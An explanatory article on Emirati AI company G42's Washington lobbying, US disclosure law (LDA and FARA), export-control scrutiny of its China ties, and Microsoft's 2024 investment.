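# G42's lobbying in Washington and the scrutiny of its China ties, 2023–24

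## G42 and the American concern about its China ties

Group 42 Holding Ltd, or G42, is an artificial intelligence and cloud computing company in Abu Dhabi, United Arab Emirates (UAE). Its chairman is also the UAE's national security adviser. In 2023 and 2024 G42 wanted advanced American chips and American partners, chiefly Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in the company (Associated Press, *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42*, 2024). While G42 lobbied in Washington, it was under pressure from US intelligence agencies, the White House and a House of Representatives committee, which were asking how closely it worked with Chinese companies.

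### Who owns and runs the company

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan launched G42 in 2018 under his Royal Group, according to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*. He was still its chair and controlling shareholder in 2023, according to Gordon's *The UAE's leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report* (2023). Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, acquired a minority stake in 2020 by transferring two of its technology companies to G42, a deal described in Khan's *UAE's Mubadala takes stake in Abu Dhabi AI firm Group 42*. The American private equity firm Silver Lake invested about $800 million in 2021, and its co-chief executive joined the board. G42 rarely discloses equity figures, so the size of each stake is hard to establish. In July 2026, G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's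 summary (2026) of a Wall Street Journal report.

Tahnoon is a brother of the UAE's president and deputy ruler of the emirate of Abu Dhabi. When Mark Mazzetti and Edward Wong of The New York Times published *Inside U.S. Efforts to Untangle an A.I. Giant's Ties to China* (2023), Tahnoon also ran an $853 billion sovereign wealth fund and oversaw the country's most valuable listed firm. An American official who complained to him about G42 was talking to both the company's owner and the head of Emirati national security.

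G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, earned his degrees in the United States and worked from 1999 to 2014 at MicroStrategy, a technology company in Virginia. In 2015 he became head of Pegasus, a subsidiary of the Emirati surveillance firm DarkMatter, Katrina Northrop reported in The Wire China. (This Pegasus is unrelated to the Israeli spyware of the same name.) Xiao later gave up his US citizenship for Emirati citizenship. He told an audience in November 2023 that he had come to the UAE to answer "a call to action from this nation", Gordon reported.

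G42's businesses include data centres, an Arabic language model, a health care company, a genome-sequencing programme and a $10 billion technology fund. It also owns 68.4 percent of Presight, a listed company that sells data-analysis and surveillance software to police forces. By late 2023 it had agreements with Microsoft, Dell and OpenAI, and a $100 million supercomputer project with the California chipmaker Cerebras.

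### Chips, licences and the Entity List

Large AI models need thousands of specialised chips, and the most important in 2023 were Nvidia's A100 and H100. The US government restricts foreign access to them through export controls, which require a seller to get a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, before sending certain goods, software or technology abroad. The rules also cover re-exports, so a buyer cannot avoid them by ordering through a third country.

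US export rules can require a licence because of the item and its destination, regardless of the buyer. Nvidia disclosed in 2023 that it now needed a licence to sell the A100 and H100 to some Middle Eastern countries, the South China Morning Post reported. In October 2023 BIS extended its chip controls to countries where it saw a higher risk of chips being diverted to China, including those in its Country Group D:4. The law-firm summary *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*, published by JD Supra, gives the UAE as its example of a D:4 country. After the change took effect on 17 November 2023, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2023), G42 needed BIS approval to lawfully receive an H100 in Abu Dhabi.

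Other American suppliers offered no way round this. G42 was the largest customer of Cerebras and later turned to Qualcomm as well, but both companies' chips are subject to the same controls, as a group of US policy scholars pointed out in CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The UAE embassy helped arrange the visit on which the paper rests.)

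Exporters may also need a licence because of who the buyer is. The Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and people to whom exporters may not send specified items without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) restated the legal test for adding a name, which requires "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the entity is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in them. Under the bureau's rules, a committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury generally makes the decision, and Congress has no seat on the committee.

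G42 already needed licences for the best chips, but a listing could have extended that requirement to everything subject to the regulations, including ordinary products that anyone else in the UAE could buy freely. Each entry on the list states which items it covers and how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will treat licence applications. BIS refuses an application if either that policy or the ordinary policy for the item calls for refusal, according to its *Entity List* guidance. A broad entry could therefore have put Dell's servers, Microsoft's software and Cerebras's machines behind a licence that BIS was likely to deny. The list covers goods, software and technology but not money, so a listing would not by itself have stopped Microsoft from buying shares, although a cloud partnership would have had little point without the hardware.

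G42's American partners had their own reasons to want the administration to accept their work with the company, but some apparently did not know it had concerns. Andrew Feldman, the head of Cerebras, told Mazzetti and Wong that he was surprised to hear of the concerns and that no official had raised them with his company.

### What the press reported in late 2023

Mazzetti and Wong published their report on 27 November 2023, ten days after the new chip rule took effect. They wrote that the CIA and other agencies had warned about G42's work with Chinese companies including Huawei, the telecommunications firm under US sanctions. Officials feared that G42 could pass American technology and the genetic data of millions of people to China. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, had brought up the company with Tahnoon at the White House in June. American officials had pushed for G42 to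 cut its Chinese ties and had mentioned possible sanctions, according to a dozen people familiar with the talks.

Much of this rests on anonymous officials describing classified material, and Mazzetti and Wong acknowledged its limits. They reported that the CIA had written a profile of Xiao but could not establish what it concluded. The evidence of Huawei's role is firmer. Officials said that Huawei had helped build G42's computing infrastructure, and a G42 executive, Talal Al Kaissi, partly confirmed this when he said the company was moving away from a "legacy technology supplier, which included Chinese hardware". G42 representatives later told CSIS that they had scrapped $1.7–2 billion worth of Chinese equipment, some of it Huawei's, so the company had depended heavily on Chinese hardware.

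Xiao's earlier career added to the suspicion. A firm he led helped run ToTok, a messaging app that Chinese engineers had helped create and that US intelligence identified in 2019 as an Emirati spying tool. Company representatives denied building it for spying.

The CIA had also sent a veteran officer to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to assess G42, Tahnoon and Xiao. This became public only in July 2026, when The Wall Street Journal reported it and The Jerusalem Post summarised the report.

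### The letter of January 2024

Five weeks after the Times report, Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo about G42. Gallagher chaired the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which the House had set up a year earlier to study competition with China. He alone signed the letter, which is dated 3 January, and the committee released it on 9 January (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2024). Raimondo had already discussed G42 with the Emiratis on a trip to the UAE in 2023.

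Gallagher's broadest charge was that G42 "works extensively" with China's military, intelligence services and state-owned entities. He attributed the main supporting claim to "documents reviewed by the Committee", which he did not attach. His six footnotes cite five news reports and one study from a Georgetown University research centre. Outsiders can therefore check only the parts that the press had already covered.

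Gallagher wrote that Xiao "operates and is affiliated with an expansive network" of Emirati and Chinese companies that develop technology with military uses and materially support the Chinese armed forces and human rights abuses. His example was Pegasus, which had opened a Beijing subsidiary with Xiao as executive director. The directorship appears in corporate records that The Wire China had examined, but Northrop also wrote that the subsidiary's activities were unclear, so the directorship is weak evidence for a claim about the Chinese military. Gallagher also described DarkMatter in the present tense as a spyware maker and an affiliate of G42. According to CSIS, DarkMatter dissolved after a scandal in 2019 and G42 reportedly absorbed large parts of it, which makes the connection closer than "affiliate" suggests, but also older.

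The letter describes G42's relationship with Huawei as "active". Pegasus agreed in 2017 to develop policing technology with Huawei, and G42's data centres contained Huawei equipment. It is less certain that the relationship was still active in January 2024, because G42 had announced a month earlier that it would drop Chinese hardware. Fortune (2023) reported Xiao as saying at the time, "We cannot work with both sides". Gallagher also predicted that Huawei could get round US controls if it gained access to advanced hardware and cloud services through G42.

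G42 worked with BGI, a Chinese genomics company, on Covid-19 testing in 2020. The UAE donated tens of thousands of the tests to Nevada, and US officials warned the state not to use them. BIS put BGI subsidiaries on the Entity List in March 2023. Gallagher later argued that G42 would supply the computing capacity for BGI to exploit genetic data it had collected from Americans. The reports he cited concern BGI's conduct, and he gave no example of G42 analysing such data.

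In his letter, Gallagher named Microsoft, Dell and OpenAI as partners whose products were "at significant risk for diversion" to G42's Chinese affiliates. The partnerships were public, and the letter identified no diversion that had already happened. *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan staff report by Senate Banking Democrats in 2026, made the more serious allegation that US intelligence had reportedly caught G42 providing technology that improved Chinese missiles. The report cited an October 2025 Financial Times article. It called the technology American, while the article's headline called it Emirati, a difference that matters for export controls.

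The letter also covers universities. Xiao held a leadership post at an Abu Dhabi AI university that has links with Chinese institutions, and G42 had signed a research agreement with Petuum, a company that came out of Carnegie Mellon University. Gallagher asked BIS to find out whether illicit transfers were taking place, without asserting that they were. He raised a similar worry about Song-Chun Zhu, a scientist who had done Pentagon-funded research in Los Angeles while enrolled in a Chinese state talent programme, and who later founded a laboratory in Beijing. In its press summary, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), the committee accused a scientist of stealing the research, an accusation that does not appear in Gallagher's letter.

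He then listed 13 subsidiaries and affiliates for BIS to examine along with G42 itself.

| Firms named | Link to G42 or Xiao | Source for the link |
| --- | --- | --- |
| G42 Shanghai Investment; Beijing Qingzi Future Network Technology | G42 subsidiaries in China, both run by its chief investment officer | The Wire China |
| Pegasus Technology (Beijing) | Xiao is executive director | The Wire China |
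| Guangzhou HeyGears Technology | 3D-printing firm; G42 invested in 2019 and Xiao is vice chairman | The Wire China |
| Beijing Yeecall Interactive Network Technology | Source of technology used in ToTok | The Wire China |
| Presight AI | G42 owns 68.4 percent | Presight |
| Hayat BioTech | Part of G42's health care business | The Wire China |
| Inception Institute of Artificial Intelligence | G42 subsidiary with research ties to Zhu | House Select Committee |
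| Five DarkMatter companies in mainland China and Hong Kong | DarkMatter is a "corporate affiliate" of G42 | House Select Committee |

Six of the 13 appear in the letter only on this list: HeyGears, Yeecall, Presight, Hayat and the two G42 subsidiaries in China. Gallagher gave no reason specific to any of them, although the test for a listing depends on specific facts about the entity.

Gallagher asked Commerce to "closely examine" whether G42 and the 13 firms belonged on the Entity List. If it decided that any of them did not, he wanted a detailed explanation by 2 February. AFP's *US lawmaker calls for probe of UAE tech firm over China ties* (2024) accurately described this as a call to consider trade curbs, but some coverage said he had urged Washington to add G42 outright. The committee can investigate and recommend, but it cannot add companies to the list. The letter imposed no restriction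 on G42, and in it Gallagher complained that BIS had never imposed one. Neither Commerce nor G42 responded when The Washington Times (2024) asked for comment.

### G42's denial

On 11 January, G42 publicly and "categorically" denied the allegations about its "supposed connections to the Chinese government and their military industrial complex", according to AFP's *UAE tech firm pushes back on concerns over China ties* (2024). It acknowledged partnerships with some Chinese companies, which it called standard industry practice, but said that since 2022 its strategy in advanced technologies had been to side entirely with its American partners and "not to engage with Chinese companies". In a fuller version of the statement, quoted by Cabral in *Abu Dhabi's G42 dismisses 'unfounded and irresponsible' report on alleged China ties*, G42 called any innuendo that it broke the law "unfounded and irresponsible".

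This directly answers Gallagher's broadest charge, for which he had published the least evidence. G42 was much vaguer about the specific charges. In the passages that AFP and Cabral quoted, the company did not mention Huawei or BGI, or say whether any contract with either was still in force. Nor did it address Xiao's posts in Chinese companies, its relationship to DarkMatter, or any of the 13 firms. When Cabral's newspaper, The National, asked for more, G42 said it was "unable to comment further".

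The claim about 2022 is hard to reconcile with what G42 did the following year. The Wire China reported that in 2023 G42's technology fund bought a $100 million stake in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and hired a former executive of the Chinese retailer JD.com to run a Shanghai office. G42 might reply that owning shares in a company is different from working with it on technology. A G42 representative later told CSIS that the ByteDance stake was a passive investment, and G42 said it had sold the stake in November 2023. The hardware is harder to explain this way, because by Al Kaissi's account G42 only began talking to Microsoft about replacing its infrastructure in late 2022, and only decided in 2023 to turn to American suppliers to upgrade its supercomputer.

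## The firms G42 hired and what the disclosure filings show

G42 issued its January 2024 denial in its own name. It may also have paid others to make its case in Washington, but no known filing or news report names a lobbying firm working for it in 2023 or 2024. G42 has no disclosed lobbying contracts, lobbyists or spending for those years.

Two federal laws would normally make such a hire public. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 (LDA) requires lobbyists to register their clients with Congress and report on them every quarter. The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA) requires people who do political work in the United States for foreign governments, companies or individuals to make fuller disclosures to the Justice Department. Web searches returned no LDA filings under "G42" or "Core42", its cloud subsidiary, and no FARA filings that name G42. Searches also returned no reports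 of a hire from Politico, Intelligence Online or OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics.

This is weaker evidence than a search of the two registers by client name would provide. It also leaves out "Group 42", the company's formal name, and its American entities. One of those, G42 USA, can be ruled out because the company did not incorporate it in Delaware until January 2025, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 to expand in US as UAE continues AI push* (2025).

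Even a search inside the registers can miss a client. The U.S. Senate register holds more than 134,000 client records, each pairing one client with one registrant. Registrants type in the names themselves, and one firm's client is listed as "CJ Lake LLC on behalf of BART". If a law firm had subcontracted work for G42, the record might also begin with the law firm's name.

There is no sign of an earlier hire either. Al-Monitor (2020), a news outlet that covers the Middle East, tracked Emirati lobbying, including by state bodies, foundations and private companies. Its tracker had no entry for G42 in July 2020, when the company was two years old.

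### Deal lawyers and other advisers

The outside advisers whose names are public worked on Microsoft's investment in G42. The American law firms Paul Hastings and Fried Frank advised G42 on the deal. MergerLinks (2024), a database of corporate deals, lists Paul Hastings, the law firm Simpson Thacher & Bartlett and the public relations agency WE Communications as advisers, but does not specify which side each advised. WE has long been Microsoft's agency, so the listing does not establish that it worked for G42.

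None of this makes the law firms lobbyists. Negotiating the terms of a share purchase with Microsoft's lawyers is not an attempt to influence the government, though a lawyer who went to senior Commerce Department officials several times to argue that G42 should stay off the Entity List might have to register. Nothing public shows that either of G42's law firms made that argument to officials.

G42 also had its own people who could speak for it. The Senate Banking Committee Democrats' report names Martin Edelman as G42's general counsel. Talal Al Kaissi, the executive who told The New York Times about the move away from Chinese hardware, had spent nine years at the UAE embassy's trade and commercial office. On 7 November 2023 he addressed American industry representatives at a lunch described in the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *Core42 Seeks to Build and Deepen Partnerships with U.S. Industry*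 (2023). A talk to possible business partners is not a lobbying contact under the LDA.

Jonathan Gannon, the CIA officer sent to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to assess G42, retired in the summer of 2025 and then courted the company as a potential client, according to *Deep diplomacy* (Gamie, 2026), which draws on The Wall Street Journal's investigation. The article does not say that G42 hired him.

### Who must register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act

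A lobbying firm has to register a client if one of its people makes more than one lobbying contact for that client and spends at least 20 percent of their time for the client on lobbying over three months. There is also a money test. In 2023 and 2024 a firm could skip registration if it expected no more than $3,000 from the client for lobbying in a quarter. For a company using its own staff, the limit was $14,000 in expenses. (ProPublica, a news organisation that runs a lobbying database, gives the second figure as $13,000, which was correct until an inflation adjustment in January 2021.)

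A lobbying contact is a communication with a covered official about legislation, regulation, policy or the running of a federal programme, including decisions on licences. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, White House staff and the senior political appointees in each department. If a hired lobbyist called Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo about G42's chip licences, that would be a lobbying contact. A call to a career licensing officer at BIS generally would not be, and neither would a written answer to an official's request for specific information.

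These limits matter because G42 itself did much of the talking to BIS. Xiao, its chief executive, took part in the negotiations that led to an understanding with the bureau in 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024). Under the 20 percent test, Xiao would have become an in-house lobbyist only if lobbying had taken up at least a fifth of his work for G42 over three months. He could have led those talks without G42 having to register anyone, so an empty LDA record would not show that the company had rarely tried to persuade officials.

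A ProPublica entry for a client with interests in semiconductor design does not mention G42, but it gives an idea of what a G42 filing might have looked like. It lists issues including US–China relations, export controls and amendments to the Export Administration Regulations, and agencies including BIS, the National Security Council and the departments of State and Defense. It also gives the previous government jobs of the people on the account, such as policy adviser to a senator and deputy assistant at the Office of the US Trade Representative. It does not show which officials they met, when, or what they asked for.

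An LDA filing would also have been useful because it should have shown the size of Sheikh Tahnoon's holding in G42. A registrant must identify any foreign entity that owns at least 20 percent of the client or largely controls its activities, and must give that entity's approximate ownership share.

Registrants must also describe any foreign entity's interest in the issues they lobby on. In a U.S. Senate *Lobbying Report* (2022), a filer with its principal place of business in Abu Dhabi reported lobbying on aviation during 2021 and stated that the Government of Abu Dhabi was a party to the US–UAE air transport agreement. A Gulf company whose business overlaps with its government's can therefore file under the LDA.

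However, how much the public learns depends on the registrant's answers. Sludge's *Foreign Interests Are Paying Millions to a Trump-Linked Lobbying Firm* (2026) reports that the New Era Fund paid Ballard Partners $1.2 million to lobby for closer US–Saudi work on defence and aerospace. The fund's registration gave a home address in Rhode Island and stated that no foreign entity was helping to pay for the lobbying. That may be true, but a reader of the filing cannot check it.

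### Adding up lobbying fees

Lobbying Disclosure Act reports give rounded sums, and the same dollar can appear in more than one report. There are no G42 filings to add up, so this example uses an invented company that had its own lobbyists and three outside firms in one quarter of 2024.

| Invented example | Actual cost | Figure in the filings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm A's fee | $44,000 | $40,000 |
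| Firm B's fee | $26,000 | $30,000 |
| Firm C's fee | $2,800 | No filing required |
| The company's own staff and expenses | $61,000 | Not reported separately |
| Company's report of all its lobbying costs | $133,800 | $130,000 |

The firms and the company each round to the nearest $10,000. Firm C falls below the $3,000 threshold and never registers the client. The company's own report covers everything it spent on lobbying, including what it paid the three firms, so it gives a better figure than the sum of all the filings. That sum is $200,000, about 50% more than the company actually spent, because it counts the fees of Firms A and B twice. If the company had no lobbyists on staff, it would file no report, and the only available total would be the $70,000 from Firms A and B, compared with $72,800 in actual fees.

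ProPublica warns that some organisations' reports include money that does not belong there, such as spending on state lobbying or other legal work.

FARA totals carry a similar risk. Al-Monitor's tracker lists $6.4 million in 2019 fees for Akin Gump, the UAE embassy's law and lobbying firm, and separately lists $298,000 that Akin Gump paid a subcontractor. If that payment came out of Akin Gump's fee, adding the two would overstate what the UAE spent.

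The thresholds also limited how much G42 could have spent on lobbying without registration. Over the eight quarters of 2023 and 2024, a single outside firm could have received at most $24,000 for lobbying without exceeding the quarterly threshold, and G42 could have spent at most $112,000 on lobbying by its own staff. Those are small sums for a company seeking a $1.5 billion investment. Larger payments could have gone unreported only if the work fell outside the legal definition of lobbying. For example, a consultant who advises a chief executive on whom to see and what to say, but never contacts an official, doesn't have to file under the LDA, whatever the fee.

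### What FARA adds

FARA is broader, covering anyone who acts at the request or under the direction of a foreign principal and, within the United States, engages in political activities, works as a public relations adviser or political consultant, or represents the principal before government officials. A foreign principal can be a government, a company or a person. FARA has no minimum payment and no 20 percent test. Unless an exemption applies, an agent must register within ten days of becoming one and before doing any work as one.

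The agent must also file the contract. For example, the Washington firm theGROUP DC filed an *Exhibit B to Registration Statement* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026) for a different Emirati client, the UAE Ministry of Investment. The contract is dated 8 May 2026, but the work's start date is 16 December 2025. The form has spaces for the date, contact, method and purpose of earlier political activities, and for the date and amount of payments. FARA registrants then report on their contacts and finances every six months and must file the materials they distribute.

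Those materials can reveal more than an LDA report. In November 2019 an Akin Gump partner emailed Congress on the UAE embassy's behalf to support sanctions on Turkey, and Al-Monitor quoted the email from the Justice Department's files. An LDA report would have shown, at most, that the firm had lobbied the Senate about sanctions. But the email identified its recipients only as "Andrew & Matt", and Al-Monitor could not confirm who they were.

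Registrants can also be vague. TheGROUP gave the same answer to three questions on its form, saying that it provides "strategic consulting and advocacy services" concerning relations between the two countries. FARA requires agents to declare the money, but figures are often missing. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *The Leniency Lobby* (2026) found confirmed sums for only two-thirds of the lobbying relationships it classed as high-risk. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, concluded in 2024 that the law gives the public only "limited visibility" into foreign influence.

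The U.S. Department of Justice's *Supplemental Statement* (2025), the form for six-monthly FARA reports, tells agents with several foreign clients to list only those for whom they cannot claim an exemption. A firm registered for another foreign client could therefore lawfully leave G42 off the form if an exemption covered its work for G42.

### Which law would have applied to G42

The FARA exemption most relevant to a foreign company allows an agent who lobbies for a foreign company or individual to register under the LDA instead. The exemption does not apply if the client is a foreign government or political party. Under Justice Department regulations, it also does not apply if a foreign government or party is the "principal beneficiary" of the work, even if a company is paying.

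G42 could reasonably argue that it counts as a company. It is a commercial group with an American private equity investor, and it wanted chips for its data centres, permission to buy them and an investment from Microsoft, all of which are usual aims for a company. Other businesses based in the Emirates have used the LDA. In 2020 the Washington subsidiary of Ecolog, a Dubai-based services company, hired a lobbyist under a domestic registration, and the Dubai company contributed $60,000, according to Al-Monitor. A government usually gains something when one of its large companies does well, and if any such gain ruled out the exemption, it would be of little use to foreign companies.

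Tahnoon's double role as company chairman and national security adviser is one of several reasons to treat the UAE as the principal beneficiary. When he met Raimondo, he told her that the Emirates saw AI as the foundation of their economy after oil, according to Nasha Niva's *How the CIA decided whether to allow the Emirates to acquire American...*, a summary of the Wall Street Journal investigation. He was arguing for the country's future, with G42 as the means. The Media Line's *UAE Ambassador Obstructs Meetings Between Emirati AI Firm and US Congressional Staffers* reports that the UAE's ambassador also stopped congressional committee staff from meeting G42 in July 2024, a decision an ordinary private company would make for itself.

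Being close to the ruling family does not automatically settle the question, but at least one firm disclosed such work in detail. In 2020 the consultancy Teneo registered to represent the family foundation of Princess Salama bint Hamdan, wife of Abu Dhabi's then crown prince. The disclosure allowed Al-Monitor to report the terms of the $3 million-a-year contract, including plans for an international communications strategy.

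The answer probably depends on what the firm was hired to do. If G42 had hired a firm to get one shipment of servers through the licensing process, the company would be the obvious beneficiary. If it had hired the firm to persuade Congress that the UAE was a safe place for American AI, the government's interest would be much harder to treat as secondary. Without a contract to examine, nobody can say which description would fit, and there is no basis for alleging that G42 or anyone working for it broke either law.

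An agent can claim the LDA exemption only by registering under the LDA, so any firm that relied on it for G42 should have left a record in the Senate register. FARA's separate exemption for commercial activity creates no such record. It can cover political work that directly furthers a foreign company's genuine business, even if a government owns the company, as long as the government does not direct the work and the work does not directly promote the government's political interests. Applying those conditions to G42 raises the same difficulty about Tahnoon's two roles.

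### Changes to FARA enforcement

On 5 February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi issued a memo that limited criminal charges under FARA to conduct resembling traditional espionage by foreign governments and shifted the department's focus to civil enforcement, as Gamie describes. She also dissolved the Foreign Influence Task Force. The memo did not repeal the duty to register or change the LDA.

A month earlier, the Justice Department had proposed regulations that would make FARA's commercial exemption harder to claim when a foreign government stands to benefit. Neither the memo nor the proposal changes what an agent for G42 would have had to file in 2023 or 2024.

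In 2024 a federal appeals court held that the Justice Department cannot sue to make someone register as a foreign agent once they have stopped working for the foreign principal. The department had tried to make the casino magnate Steve Wynn register as an agent of China. Under that ruling, if someone did unregistered work for G42 in 2023 or 2024 and has since stopped, the department could not use a civil suit to force a late filing.

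## Other routes to US officials: direct talks, the embassy and Microsoft

G42 could make its case in Washington without hiring a lobbyist. Its chief executive negotiated with BIS, the UAE embassy had an ambassador and its own lobbyists, and Microsoft needed US officials to accept its investment in G42. A search for filings that name G42 as a client would not find any of this.

### The 2023 understanding with BIS

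Bloomberg Law reported on 16 April 2024, citing people familiar with the discussions, that G42 held talks with BIS in 2023 and agreed to reduce its presence in China and turn to American technology. According to the report, G42 faced "potentially punitive measures from Washington" if it refused.

The headline calls the arrangement a "secret pact", but the article uses the looser term "understanding". Neither BIS nor G42 has published its terms, so outsiders cannot tell which Chinese holdings it covered, who would check that G42 complied, or what BIS offered in return. The punitive measures may have been a listing on the Entity List, or the sanctions that US officials had mentioned to the Emiratis that year.

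Xiao presumably argued for his company in these talks, as a lobbyist would have done. But BIS controlled access to the chips G42 wanted and could have made its other American purchases much harder. When G42 gave up assets in response to that threat, it was mostly BIS that had persuaded G42.

When Gallagher complained in his January 2024 letter that BIS had never imposed restrictions on G42, BIS had already used the threat of them to obtain a promise. The understanding also adds to the doubts about G42's claim to have turned away from Chinese companies in 2022, since a year later G42 still had enough of a presence in China for BIS to want it cut.

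### A CIA officer as go-between

In 2023 the CIA sent an officer, Jonny Gannon, to assess G42. He worked under diplomatic cover at the US embassy in Abu Dhabi and examined G42's leadership, technology partnerships and security practices, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the Wall Street Journal investigation of July 2026. Emirati officials later also learned from him what G42 would have to change before Washington let it have sensitive technology.

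G42 later reduced its exposure to China, replaced Chinese equipment and accepted extra security requirements. The Journal reported that the operation helped ease suspicion of the company. It is hard to say how much of this was Gannon's doing, because BIS was making similar demands that year and Jake Sullivan had raised G42 with Tahnoon directly.

Gannon was a US official telling a foreign company's backers what his government expected, which is close to the reverse of lobbying. But his position was awkward, because he was judging whether Washington could trust G42 while helping the Emiratis earn that trust. After he retired in 2025, he courted G42 as a potential client. The Jerusalem Post reported no business arrangement between him and G42 during his CIA service, and it included no response from the CIA, G42 or the UAE.

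### What G42 gave up

Xiao announced in December 2023 that G42 would drop its Chinese hardware suppliers. News that it had sold its stakes in Chinese companies followed in February 2024. "I'm glad to see G42 reduce its investment exposure to Chinese companies," Gallagher said on 10 February, in a statement quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure*. He did not withdraw his request that Commerce look into the company.

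Accounts differ on whether G42 had finished selling. Export Compliance Daily reported a completed sale. The Circuit's *China hawks in Congress debate Microsoft-G42 deal*, which summarises a May 2024 Politico article, reports that G42 announced in February that it "is divesting" its stakes. In July the House Select Committee was still describing a pledge to wind down G42's Chinese investments. G42 may have sold its best-known holding, the ByteDance stake, well before the rest. Neither Export Compliance Daily nor The Circuit named a buyer. The buyer's identity matters because Tahnoon, G42's chairman, oversees other large investment funds. If one of those had bought the stakes, G42 would have kept its promise, but Tahnoon would still have influence over the assets.

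G42 also took time to remove its Huawei equipment. According to The Circuit, the company had "signaled a willingness" by May 2024 to replace hardware from Huawei and other Chinese vendors, which suggests that some was still in place. G42 later told CSIS how much Chinese equipment it had scrapped. The amount suggests a real and expensive change, but the figure is the company's own.

The end of G42's Chinese partnerships is the hardest concession to check. The company never published a list of the contracts it had ended. In July two House committee chairmen wrote that G42 and its affiliates still had "active ties" to entities linked to China, but they gave no example and cited no source for that claim.

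G42 and the US government explained the concessions differently. *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (Lim, 2024) cited Bloomberg's report that G42 was selling its Chinese stakes in exchange for assured access to American technology such as Nvidia chips. G42 told Bloomberg that it simply wanted to work with the most sophisticated AI companies, which were American. Both explanations could be true, since G42 could not have worked with those companies for long without Washington's consent. "Assured" was probably too strong, because the transfer of advanced chips was still being negotiated in July 2024.

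### The embassy's lobbyists

Akin Gump lobbies for the UAE embassy and subcontracts some of the work. The embassy is the client, so the fees it pays do not count as G42's spending, even where the work may have helped the company.

Akin received $3,254,295.81 from the embassy in the second half of 2024. That was 72 percent of its earnings from all the foreign clients listed in its FARA statement to the U.S. Department of Justice. Akin described the work as covering the Abraham Accords (the agreements that normalised relations between Israel and several Arab states), military cooperation, aid to refugees, cybersecurity and the "implementation of best practices in relation to sanctions and export controls".

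The statement lists each contact Akin made for the embassy. Only one entry concerns export controls. It records a call on 1 November 2024 about "Export controls cooperation", apparently with Eric Beane, a deputy under secretary at Commerce and the only BIS official on the list. The entry mentions neither chips nor G42, and the call may have been about something else, since Washington was also pressing the UAE at the time to stop restricted goods from reaching Russia.

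Most of the other entries have no obvious link to technology. Akin asked Senate offices to meet newly arrived Emirati diplomats, exchanged texts with Representative Vicente Gonzalez of Texas about US–UAE relations, and sent Florida politicians dozens of invitations to the UAE Healthy Kidney 5K Run.

This statement covers the period from 1 July 2024, eleven weeks after the Microsoft deal, so it cannot show whether Akin advocated for G42 while BIS was negotiating with the company or while Microsoft was planning its investment. Any record of that would be in Akin's statements for 2023 and the first half of 2024.

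Bullpen Strategy Group, a subcontractor that handled the press, worked during part of that earlier period. In its statement to the U.S. Department of Justice for the second half of 2023, Bullpen particularly emphasised the UAE's break with Qatar and Qatari state media. The two countries had restored relations in 2021, so Bullpen may have been reusing an old description. It listed contacts with seven news organisations, including Politico on 4 December, a week after The New York Times published its investigation of G42. Bullpen gave the purpose of all these contacts as "bilateral relations", which could cover G42 or many other subjects.

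A third firm, Gilliland & McKinney, has been an Akin subcontractor on the UAE account since April 2019, according to Al-Monitor. The firm told the U.S. Department of Justice that it advised the embassy on subjects including export control compliance.

| Firm | Period | Income from work for the embassy | Closest subject to G42 in its description of the work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bullpen Strategy Group | July–December 2023 | $195,000 | None |
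| Akin Gump | July–December 2024 | $3,254,296 | Best practices on sanctions and export controls |
| Gilliland & McKinney | November 2024–April 2025 | $192,825 | Compliance with sanctions and export controls |

None of these descriptions mentions AI or G42, but Akin was more specific in its next statement to the U.S. Department of Justice. There it reported sending congressional offices dozens of meeting requests on the embassy's behalf about "AI and MGX", starting in late January 2025. (MGX is an Abu Dhabi investment company that G42 and Mubadala set up in 2024.) It also described its work for a Swiss government agency as an effort to change Switzerland's "tier" under US export control law. The absence of AI from the embassy's entries in late 2024 is therefore some evidence that Akin was not yet lobbying on it.

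The embassy had other problems in Congress, where Democrats were trying in December 2024 to block a large weapons sale to the UAE. That month American Defense International, another Akin subcontractor, distributed a Reuters article by Zengerle (2024), *Biden to report to US Congress on UAE assurance*, about the UAE's assurance that it was not arming a Sudanese paramilitary force. Akin paid the firm $220,000 in the second half of 2024.

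The biggest gap in these filings is contact by the embassy's own staff. Accredited diplomats do not have to register under FARA, so Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba could have argued for G42 in Washington without the filings showing it. An embassy spokesperson told Alper, a Reuters reporter, in July 2024 that the embassy had met and talked with many of the House Select Committee's members and staff in recent months about US–UAE work on controlling advanced technologies. The embassy seems to have dealt with the committee itself, since Akin listed no contact with the committee on its behalf for the second half of 2024, although Akin did write to committee staff for the Marshall Islands and Palau.

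### Microsoft's investment

Microsoft and G42 announced their deal in mid-April 2024. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion for a minority stake, leaving Tahnoon as the controlling shareholder, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud platform, and the two companies planned to bring digital infrastructure to countries in the Middle East, Central Asia and Africa, the Associated Press reported. Microsoft would therefore supply computing for which G42 had partly relied on Huawei equipment.

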